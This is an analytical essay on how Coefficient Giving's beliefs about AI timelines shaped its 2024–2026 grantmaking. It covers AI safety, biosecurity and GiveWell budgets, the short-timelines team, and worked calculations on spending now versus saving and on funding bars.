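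Higher spending and shorter timelines also share a cause, the growth of AI companies' revenue. That growth shortened Oehlsen's timelines, and it is expected to make many of the companies' employees and investors rich enough to become major donors. Spending would therefore have risen as timelines shortened even if the foundation had ignored the forecasts.

### Assets, faster spending and AI's larger share

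The assets available to Good Ventures grew by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, as Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports. AI commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. A rough calculation divides that growth into three parts:

*growth in AI grants* = *growth in assets* × *growth in giving relative to assets* × *growth in AI's share of giving*

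Total giving rose about 3.1-fold, from $650 million to $2 billion. Assets grew 1.5-fold, so giving relative to assets rose 2.1-fold. AI's share of giving nearly doubled, from 26% to about 50%, which accounts for the rest of the growth in AI grants. If the total includes the full promise to GiveWell, giving relative to assets rose 2.7-fold and AI's share rose only 1.5-fold.

| Part of the growth | With GiveWell grants made so far | With the full GiveWell commitment |
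|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' assets | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Giving relative to those assets | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |
| AI's share of giving | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |

The calculation suggests that growth in donors' wealth explains only a small part of the increase, and that most of it came from faster spending overall and a larger share for AI. The calculation is crude because the assets may have grown further in 2026, and because including money from other donors makes giving look faster relative to Good Ventures' assets.

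The faster pace has explanations that do not depend on AI timelines. Reid wrote that the main driver was Tuna and Moskovitz's long-standing wish to spend faster. Coefficient Giving supported the decision because it expected more funding from others and thought its grantees needed time to grow. Giving outside AI and biosecurity roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, or roughly tripled if the full commitment to GiveWell is included.

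The foundation's earlier plan to double AI and biosecurity spending may explain AI's larger share in 2025, but growth in 2026 went far beyond that plan. Doubling the 2024 total would have brought spending to $396 million, close to the $416 million it reached in 2025, although staff had probably meant to double a 2023 figure.

Berger's reason for the growth in 2025 had more to do with research than with AI timelines. He said better AI models had made AI safety experiments easier, so progress was now limited mainly by a shortage of money and people rather than of promising research directions. The technical safety team, which had started slowly, published a detailed request for proposals and simplified its approvals.

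An increase in fundable projects could have produced this growth even if nobody had changed their forecast. The evidence does not fully separate this explanation from a shift toward shorter AI timelines, because better AI models are evidence for shorter timelines and also give researchers more realistic systems to study.

### Faster approvals and larger grants

In 2026, the foundation was shorter on staff than on money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 forum post apparently by Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance team, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in grants in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

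The same post shows that shorter timelines do not always speed up spending. As staff came to expect AI sooner, they put more effort into creating organisations to fill gaps that no applicant had addressed. They had to choose the gap, find a founder and help start the project, which took far more of their time per dollar granted than judging applications. They closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this work.

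A commenter doubted that staff time was such a limit and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. The reply, also apparently from Muehlhauser, was that some groups could use more money productively but not well enough to clear the foundation's current bar. Others were waiting for staff to review them or wanted to depend less on a single funder. So the AI programme turned down some useful work even though it was in a hurry.

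Oehlsen described two changes that let the same staff spend more. First, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The foundation approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. Second, the foundation made larger grants. Its largest ever for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand alignment research. That is more than the technical safety team gave in all of 2025. Most of the foundation's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026.

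Shorter timelines may have motivated these changes, in which case faster approval is part of how they affected spending, not a competing explanation. The sequence of events in 2026 fits this. By March, Berger had accepted shorter timelines but expected limited staff time to hold back growth. That spring, Rosenfeld and a colleague led a project to speed up grantmaking. By September, Oehlsen still considered staff time the main limit, but each grantmaker could move much more money.

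The largest grants do not appear to depend on transformative AI arriving early. Tsimerman's institute will encourage leading mathematicians to take up AI safety, which could take years to produce results, and Epoch AI's grant lasts three years. Much of this work could still help if transformative AI arrives in 2028, and little of it will have been wasted if it arrives in 2040. An overall increase in AI spending is therefore good evidence that the leaders saw AI as more urgent, but weak evidence that they had shifted money towards projects that are useful only if AI comes early.

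### A team for short timelines

Since 2025, the foundation has had one team, Short Timelines Special Projects, looking for initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. Its leader, Claire Zabel, previously ran the foundation's work on building fields related to catastrophic risk, and oversaw biosecurity for part of that time (Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*).

Berger wrote that one of the foundation's goals early in 2025 was to be able to respond faster if AI timelines turned out to be short. According to the November 2025 advertisement, Zabel's team was part of the AI programme and would prepare for the possibility that transformative AI arrives before most of the people who matter understand how fast AI is progressing.

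By May 2026, Coefficient Giving was describing the team's mission as ensuring that "if money can improve outcomes in a world of short AI timelines, it does". The team takes on projects that other teams do not cover well enough. Its staff can make grants, do their own research, recruit founders, bring senior people together or work with companies.

Oehlsen contrasted Zabel's team with the foundation's other AI teams, which specialise by subject and "hedge across different possible timelines". For example, a governance grantmaker might support both an emergency plan for the next two years and a training programme for future officials. Zabel's team would probably leave the training programme to others.

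### Whether the team has a timeline bucket

The first test is whether a budget is reserved for one view of AI timelines, and the team comes closer to passing it than anything else the foundation has created. It has its own staff, who work on the assumption that AI will come soon, and staff time is the foundation's scarcest resource.

But the team has no known budget for money or staff. It is unclear from the advertisements whether Zabel can approve grants from a reserved sum or must compete with the other AI teams for shared money. There is also no equivalent team for long timelines. A foundation that divided its AI money between timeline views would normally give each view a budget, but here one team covers short timelines and the others cover a range of dates.

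The second test concerns the measure of success. The team's mission is specific to short timelines, as the mission of an early AI bucket's manager would be. Suppose an emergency project would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if transformative AI arrives by 2029, and do nothing if it arrives later. A general project at the same cost would reduce the chance by 0.05 points whenever AI arrives. The bucket's manager would choose the emergency project however unlikely AI was to arrive by 2029. A funder with a shared measure would choose it only if the chance of arrival by then were above 50%.

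Zabel's team could develop the emergency project without deciding that question. Its staff might find the best options for early AI, and the division's leaders might then use probabilities to compare them with everything else. This would divide the work between specialists without requiring a separate standard. Muehlhauser's apparent reply mentions a funding bar, which shows that some comparison limits AI grants, but not whether it applies to Zabel's team. No separate bar or measure of success for the team is known.

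The evidence is also mixed on the third test, which is how money moves when beliefs about timelines change. Leaders chose to create a short-timelines team, which resembles a decision to set up a new bucket more than the result of a formula. Yet they also wanted a shared view of the evidence. One possible task for a new senior employee in 2026 was to help set the division's "house view on AI timelines". Three years earlier, Schukraft had said that the foundation had no single view on such questions. A house view would be useful for choosing among projects that share a budget, but much less useful if each timeline view had its own budget.

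Coefficient Giving's November 2025 advertisement also listed the task of writing a memo on how much of the division's work was "betting on short timelines" and how to increase or decrease that amount. This implies that leaders can adjust the bet across the whole portfolio. The memo, if anyone wrote it, would be better evidence than the grant totals, but no public version is known.

The foundation also had fewer in-house researchers to produce such a forecast after Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith left in 2025. Berger was glad that they could do similar work elsewhere, but he wanted more staff who could turn research on AI's future into funding plans. He was considering rebuilding an internal AI research team.

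Berger's account of the general method makes a separate timeline budget less likely but doesn't rule one out. He wrote that the foundation had historically tried to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes and sometimes across them. It still faced "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but because most budgets were growing, he wanted staff to spend less time on small trade-offs and more on ambitious projects. When money is plentiful, Zabel can pursue projects that assume AI will arrive early without anyone having to decide how much money that view should get.

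### Biosecurity's growth alongside AI

Biosecurity grants more than doubled in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's spring *Request for Proposals Biosecurity*, the team expected to direct over $100 million in 2026, and it had directed more than $150 million by September. If short AI timelines had drawn money away from other catastrophic risks, biosecurity should have been one of the first causes to lose funding, since the same division runs the AI and biosecurity programmes.

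Biosecurity grants grew at nearly the same rate as AI grants. The foundation committed about $5.60 to AI for every dollar it committed to biosecurity in 2024, and $5.40 in 2025. The 2026 figure may be around $6.70, but it compares a full-year forecast for AI with a partial figure for biosecurity, so the final figure is likely to be lower. The big shift from biosecurity to AI came before 2024. In 2016, biosecurity received almost twice as much as AI.

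Part of the explanation is that faster AI progress can make biosecurity more valuable. The forum announcement *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* warns that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons. The foundation was also hiring biosecurity grantmakers to work specifically on the connection between AI and biology.

In the earlier example of two $1 billion programmes, a higher chance that AI would arrive in a certain period raised the AI programme's benefit to 0.06 percentage points, above biosecurity's 0.04. If the same progress in AI made biological catastrophe 50% more likely, and the biosecurity programme still removed the same fraction of the risk, its benefit would also be 0.06 points, and the funder would have no reason to prefer the AI programme.

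Biosecurity funding also had reasons to grow that did not depend on AI. With support from one of the foundation's grantees, more than 30 scientists warned in late 2024 about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. The biosecurity team had also developed a plan against engineered pandemics that included protective equipment, safer buildings, better detection and faster medical treatments. Such plans give a funder more projects to support.

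There is no sign that biosecurity lost money because of shorter AI timelines. Its funding might still have grown faster without them, since the foundation's leaders had limited time and chose to spend much of it on AI. AI funding rose by roughly $650 million from 2025 to 2026, several times biosecurity's entire budget. Nobody has published an estimate of how the foundation would have divided that money if AI had seemed decades away.

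The growth in biosecurity grants also cannot show whether short AI timelines have kept the foundation from taking up risks that have little to do with AI. The foundation's work on catastrophic risks falls largely under its AI and biosecurity funds. A third fund, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, supports research, careers and communities that span both. The funds are divided by type of risk and type of work, not by date, and they leave little room for a danger such as nuclear war.

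## AI timelines in the global health budget

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. The money pays for vaccines, vitamin supplements, malaria prevention and similar work. The foundation named rapid AI progress as one reason for spending it sooner. Global health has its own budget so that it doesn't compete with causes such as AI safety, but beliefs about AI can still change how fast that budget is spent.

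### Disagreements that no forecast can settle

After renaming itself Coefficient Giving, the foundation restated the case for separate budgets. It now had four main worldviews instead of the three from 2018, and its central argument was now incommensurable values, which had been one objection among several then. It contrasted someone who adds up the welfare of all sentient beings over millions of years with someone who cares especially about reciprocity and social bonds among people alive today. More information would not settle their dispute, and neither would converting everything into lives saved today, because they disagree about what kind of thing matters.

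The foundation acknowledged that this is a controversial position in philosophy. It generally divides money among worldviews by how credible it finds each one, even though it expects this to do less good by any single standard than it otherwise could. In 2018, Karnofsky planned a compromise between credence and the amount at stake. The restatement leans further towards credence and gives no formula.

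None of the four worldviews includes a date for transformative AI, and the argument about values is no reason to add one. The restatement also repeats the arguments from diminishing returns and flexibility, which are reasons to fund some projects suited to AI arriving early and others suited to it arriving late, but one budget can pay for both.

The distinction between the worldviews has changed since 2018, when near-termists were people who counted benefits within about 50 years. The restatement describes global health and wellbeing as a worldview that favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains. Its catastrophic-risk worldview covers events that could cause extraordinary harm, as well as those that could permanently limit humanity's future. An AI disaster in 2032 would fall within the old near-termist horizon, but work to prevent it would lack the feedback that the global health worldview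 now favours.

### What 1,000x means

Within global health, staff do use a common scale. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A 1% rise in income counts the same for everyone, so a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year is worth 100 units.

Open Philanthropy values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 units. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for such a year, which is $25,000 to $500,000 for someone earning $50,000. The foundation chose a figure within this range.

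The funding bar is the number of units that each dollar must produce. A grant must save one healthy year per $50 at a bar of 2,000x, or per $100 at 1,000x. In one of the foundation's simplified examples, $350,000 would help a team develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. After allowing for the chance that regulators never adopt the scanner, staff expected the grant to save about 23,000 healthy years. That is about $15 per healthy year, or 6,500x, well above either bar. Staff treat a 10% chance of a 30,000x return as equal to a near-certain 3,000x, so the global health budget can fund grants that are unlikely to succeed.

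The cut in July 2026 returned the bar to roughly its level of 2022:

| Date | Bar | Cost of a healthy year at the bar | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,100–1,200x | $83–91 | $350 million |
| October 2023 | Slightly over 2,000x | Just under $50 | $300 million over three years |
| December 2025 | About 2,000x | $50 | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | $100 | $1 billion for 2026 |

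Older figures need care. Open Philanthropy once valued a healthy year at $50,000, so "1,000x" then meant $50 a year instead of $100.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for the higher bar. Its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had found more cost-effective causes within global health. It was also reconsidering the split between the two portfolios, partly because there were more good grants to make on catastrophic risks, and it planned to spend less on global health than staff had expected. AI therefore probably helped to raise the bar in 2023, as one of the risks competing for money, and to lower it in 2026, as a reason to hurry.

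### Why the commitment grew

In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving said its main reason for the increase was that it expected much more money for global health in the future, from Good Ventures and from other donors, many of them likely to be enriched by AI companies. As with its AI grants, this was a reason to spend sooner, both to fund the cheapest ways of saving lives while they were still available and to give charities time to grow.

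Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the forecast of future money as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to global health. If each turned out to be half of what staff expected, the total would be an eighth of the forecast. Staff thought the money was as likely to be much larger than they anticipated as to be low or zero.

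GiveWell gained so much because its returns diminish slowly. With logarithmic returns, halving the bar would double a budget, but the commitment to GiveWell rose 5.7-fold. GiveWell's other donors already pay for many of its best grants, so the foundation's money goes mostly to grants near the bar, of which GiveWell has many. Health delivery programmes are also easier to expand than research or advocacy.

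GiveWell had been preparing to spend more. According to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and expected its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years. GiveWell attributed the growth in its grantmaking to this larger team, more experience, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower funding threshold, and did not mention AI.

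GiveWell measures grants against cash transfers to very poor people, and in 2026 it lowered its threshold from 8 times that benchmark to 6 times. By the foundation's conversion, its own bar of 1,000x equals about 4.5 times the cash benchmark, so GiveWell's weakest grants still looked about a third better than the foundation's weakest. Foundation staff said that if the gap remained, they might raise their bar or move more money to GiveWell.

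That conversion is partly a compromise between two teams of researchers. In a 2025 comparison, Coefficient Giving's staff rated the foundation's own grants, many of them speculative, about three times as highly as GiveWell's researchers did. Researchers who use the same unit and work on the same cause can still disagree widely about what a grant will achieve. Coefficient Giving averaged the two teams' estimates, weighting them equally, instead of giving each team a budget.

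In July the foundation called the increase a one-off surge. It gave future funding and AI as its first two reasons, and Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster as its third. It did not say how much less it would have given if AI had seemed further away.

### Two decision-makers with different timelines

Chief executive Alexander Berger, who had recently come to expect faster AI progress, explained the July decision together with Otis Reid, who runs global health and wellbeing. They wrote that they "do not have the same timelines", but gave no dates and did not say which of them expected transformative AI sooner.

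They agreed about what timelines implied for the pace of spending. They and Good Ventures expect that the world could become massively richer if it handles transformative AI safely, and would then need less help from health and development donors, so money saved until then would do less good. A higher chance that transformative AI ever arrives, or an earlier expected date, is therefore a reason to spend a fixed global health budget faster.

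This agreement let them act without settling on a date, but it covered only the direction of the change. One might think AI justifies spending 10% more this year and the other 100% more. They still had to choose one figure, and they did not explain how. Neither man received a share of the budget to spend according to his own forecast.

Short timelines also affect what the money should buy, and the reasons for spending it quickly can conflict. In 2026 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell jointly made a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the foundation's largest ever. Nets can protect children long before AI transforms the economy. In September the foundation offered $10 million to $50 million or more each to new or growing funds that might later absorb over $100 million from other donors. Those funds are a good response to an expected wave of donations, but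 someone who thinks AI will soon end the need for aid has less reason to support them.

Berger and Reid also disagreed that year about the value of GiveWell's grants. Berger saw modest extra value in them because they are safer and better supported by evidence than much of the foundation's own work, so they add some worldview diversification. Reid thought comparing returns already captured these benefits. Their disagreement goes back to the "straightforward charity" bucket of 2018, which was supposed to receive about 10% of all capital.

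In December 2025, the foundation expected GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over 10% of its giving in 2026. The July commitment raised that share to more than a third of all it expected to commit. Karnofsky had argued only for enough straightforward charity to count as a serious commitment, so his argument cannot explain most of the increase.

### Giving now or waiting a year

Suppose the foundation can spend a dollar on global health today or invest it for a year at 5%. Each year there is a chance *h* that AI removes the need for this kind of giving, in which case the saved money does no good. The expected value of waiting, in today's dollars of good, is

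1.05 × (1 − *h*).

If *h* is 2%, waiting turns a dollar into $1.029 of expected good, so the foundation should wait. If *h* is 10%, the result is $0.945, so it should spend now. Waiting and spending now are equally good when *h* is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. The differences grow the longer the money stays invested.

| Yearly chance that AI removes the need | $1 saved for one year | $1 saved for ten years | Median wait until the need is gone |
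|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.03 | $1.33 | 34 years |
| 4.8% | $1.00 | $1.00 | 14 years |
| 10% | $0.95 | $0.57 | 7 years |

In this example, someone who expects the need to end around 2060 should save, and someone who expects it to end around 2033 should spend. The dividing line is about 2040. If Berger's and Reid's expected dates fell on opposite sides of it, they could agree that shorter timelines favour spending sooner and still disagree about whether to spend or save. If both dates fell on the same side, their disagreement about timelines would hardly matter.

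However, *h* is the yearly chance that the need disappears, not the chance that transformative AI arrives. AI would end the need only if the transition went well and the benefits reached the poorest people. If transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year but would end the need in only 40% of cases, *h* would be 4% and saving would still be worthwhile. Someone with very short timelines can therefore still see a case for saving some of the money.

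Among other simplifications, the example treats each dollar as equally useful however many the foundation spends, so the best plan is always to spend everything or nothing. If returns were logarithmic, the best plan would be to spend a share *h* (2% or 10%) of the remaining money each year, whatever the investment return. GiveWell's returns diminish more slowly than that, so the investment return still matters, but the best amount to spend changes gradually.

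AI is also only one of many factors that affect how fast to spend. In 2022, Open Philanthropy simulated several of these factors together and found that it could do the most good by spending roughly 8–10% of its remaining assets for this kind of work each year. In an earlier analysis, it had found a range of spending levels to be nearly equally good, and it deferred to Tuna and Moskovitz's preference for spending quickly. When the options are that close, a modest disagreement about timelines makes little difference to how much good the money does.

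Other omissions point in different directions:

- New donors may make good grants scarcer, which favours spending now.
- Saved money could grow much faster than 5% during an AI boom, which favours waiting.
- AI could make some poor countries poorer, which would make savings more valuable.
- A catastrophe would make savings worthless, but it would also cut short the lives that spending now had saved.

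The two main reasons for spending quickly both depend on the success of AI companies, so the new money may be most plentiful when poor people need it least. If AI progress stalls, the expected donations may never come, but poor people will still need them, and the foundation would wish it had saved more.

The example also assumes that money in the global health bucket can't be moved to other causes, so any left over when the need ends is wasted. If the foundation could move the leftover money to another cause and do half as much good with it, the break-even chance would double to about 9.5%. Short timelines are therefore a stronger reason to spend when the budgets are kept strictly separate.

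By the third test, timelines seem to have been treated here as a probability that affected how fast one budget was spent. Berger and Reid wrote about a "fixed pot", and the AI argument did not require redividing money between global health and other worldviews. But they published no value for anything like *h*, so outsiders cannot tell whether they used a model or simply gave AI some weight in their judgement.

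### Preparing health programmes for transformative AI

The foundation also set aside a small sum to study how AI could change global health. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, was open until 21 August 2026 and did not cover health projects that use AI as a tool. Staff expected to award $10 million to $30 million, equal to 1–3% of the commitment to GiveWell. Deena Mousa, a program officer, wrote that global health philanthropists had historically assumed the future would be relatively similar to the past.

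Staff described several possible futures. AI might compress decades of medical progress into a few years, leaving regulators and delivery systems as the main obstacles. It might cause explosive economic growth, which would make it technically possible to end poverty quickly but would not guarantee that this happened. Or it might automate the call centres, software outsourcing and factory work through which poor countries have hoped to develop, and shrink the tax revenue that pays for their health systems.

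In the example above, explosive growth that reached the poorest people would reduce the need for donations, while the loss of a route out of poverty could increase it. Staff suggested projects such as preparing clinical trials and regulators in poorer countries for a large number of new treatments, studying how governments could raise revenue as wages shrink, and tracking AI's effects on outsourced jobs every quarter. They also suggested researching how the foundation's cost-effectiveness estimates should change.

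The call nearly passes the first test because it reserved money for people who take transformative AI seriously. But the money was not tied to a date, and applicants could prepare for any of the scenarios or several at once. The call fails the second test because staff would judge proposals by their expected impact on health and economic prosperity. Staff wrote that the core questions of global health stayed the same: who is helped, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative. They did not want applicants to assume that one scenario was certain.

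AI timelines still affect which projects make sense. The foundation noted that trial networks and regulatory capacity take a long time to build. If AI produces a wave of new medicines in 2029, a two-year grant made in late 2026 might be just in time. If the wave comes in 2045, a funder could wait until it knows more about which diseases and countries will matter.

Staff excluded catastrophes and human extinction, which they left to the foundation's Navigating Transformative AI fund. The global health team would therefore consider an AI transition that left a billion people poorer but not one that killed everyone, even though it could measure both in the same unit.

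### A criticism from outside

Eric Dalva argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the larger commitment to GiveWell was a mistake. He thought donations to work on AI, biosecurity, American democracy, reproductive technology and new farming methods would have a much higher expected return over ten years than donations to global health, under a wide range of beliefs about those causes.

Other readers replied that the foundation had far more money to give, so the $1 billion might not reduce funding for those causes. One quoted Moskovitz as saying that budgets were surging in all categories. Dalva said he would be much less opposed if that were true, since he had assumed the money was coming from the areas he preferred.

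The reply answers the fear of cuts well, but it doesn't show that global health was the best use of the extra money, which could have gone to other causes. The stronger defence is that AI grants depended on scarce staff time, while GiveWell could use large sums with little extra work by the foundation. Dalva also asked whether the foundation publishes details of how it divides money between worldviews, and nobody in the discussion supplied any.

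His argument did not depend on future generations. Ten years is well within the period that near-termists care about, so a near-termist who expected AI soon could make the same complaint.

### When present lives are enough to justify AI grants

To meet the global health bar of $100 per healthy year, a $1 billion AI safety programme must buy 10 million healthy years. If AI soon caused human extinction, and the 8 billion people alive each lost 40 healthy years, the total loss would be 320 billion years. Ten million is about 0.003% of that, so the programme meets the bar if it cuts the probability of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 32,000.

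If extinction came much later, when people alive today had only 10 years left on average, they would lose 80 billion years of life. The programme would then have to cut the probability by 0.0125 points, four times as much.

| Years lost by each person alive today | Reduction needed at 1,000x | Reduction needed at 2,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.003 percentage points | 0.006 points |
| 10 | 0.0125 points | 0.025 points |

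After Open Philanthropy lowered the global health bar to 1,000x, an AI programme would need to reduce risk by only half as much to meet it. The change was meant to pay for more bed nets, but it also made AI safety easier to justify by global health's own standards.

In the earlier hypothetical example of two $1 billion programmes, AI safety work reduced the chance of catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points when staff gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving in the relevant period. That reduction would be about eight times what the bar requires if each person would lose 40 years of life, and twice if each would lose 10. No one has shown that a real $1 billion would achieve as much.

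Short timelines strengthen the case for AI safety work because they make a catastrophe more likely within the lifetimes of people alive today, and an earlier catastrophe would take more years of life from them. Suppose transformative AI would bring a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks it has a 60% chance of arriving soon faces a 6% risk, and would fund $1 billion of safety work if it removed about 1/1,900 of that risk. Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 10% faces a 1% risk, and would need the same money to remove about 1/320 of it. Both value present lives equally, but the second person needs the work to remove six times as large a share of the risk.

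The calculations count every lost year as fully healthy and give no weight to people not yet born. They also leave out disasters short of extinction, and including those could strengthen the case for AI safety by these standards.

### Reasons to keep the budgets apart

Karnofsky foresaw this overlap in the 2018 update for Open Philanthropy, where he called it a "distinct possibility" that near-termist, human-centric standards could by themselves justify some work on catastrophic risks. He mentioned it while explaining why he wanted a separate bucket for straightforward charity, since a budget for people alive today might otherwise fund projects that were hard to explain.

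The restatement's main argument for separate budgets does not apply here. A near-termist can compare healthy years lost to malaria with healthy years lost to an AI catastrophe without resolving any dispute about values, because both are measured in the same unit. Keeping the budgets separate would need a different justification.

The evidence for grants to reduce extinction risk is harder to check than the evidence for global health grants. Global health staff will fund a long shot with a 10% chance of success, and after a few dozen such grants they can count how many worked. Nobody can observe whether a grant cut the chance of extinction by 0.003 points or by 0.0003, and that difference decides whether it meets the bar. GiveWell warns that estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that are very hard to judge. Its researchers' estimates for more ordinary grants differed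 from the foundation's by a factor of three, and their estimates for AI safety could easily be further apart.

Separate budgets also limit the harm from a mistaken forecast. If global health money moved to AI whenever timelines shortened, one error could damage both portfolios. Health programmes would lose and regain funding as expert opinion changed, although clinics and governments need to plan years ahead. In the restatement, Coefficient Giving says that reasoning from several starting points helps guard against blind spots. A global health team that relied on the AI team's probabilities would provide less of that protection.

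Coefficient Giving passes equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, which moves money into global health without requiring anyone to compare a malaria grant with an AI grant.

The best objection to the separation is that it could leave both sides worse off, because it keeps the health budget from funding the next AI grant even when near-termists and longtermists agree that it would do more good than the next health grant. But the catastrophic-risk budget should usually have funded such a grant already. At $100 per healthy year, the 320 billion years at stake are worth $32 trillion, so near-termists would pay up to that much per "world saved". The last longtermist dollar that Cotra studied in 2021 cost about $200 trillion per world saved. By that standard, longtermists would approve every grant that near-termists would approve on these grounds, and many that near-termists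 would reject.

Near-termists therefore lose little from the separation as long as the catastrophic-risk budget has enough money and staff to make those grants. The foundation has not published the AI programme's current bar in these terms. In 2026 the programme was short of staff, not money, so transferring the global health budget to it would not have removed the main obstacle.
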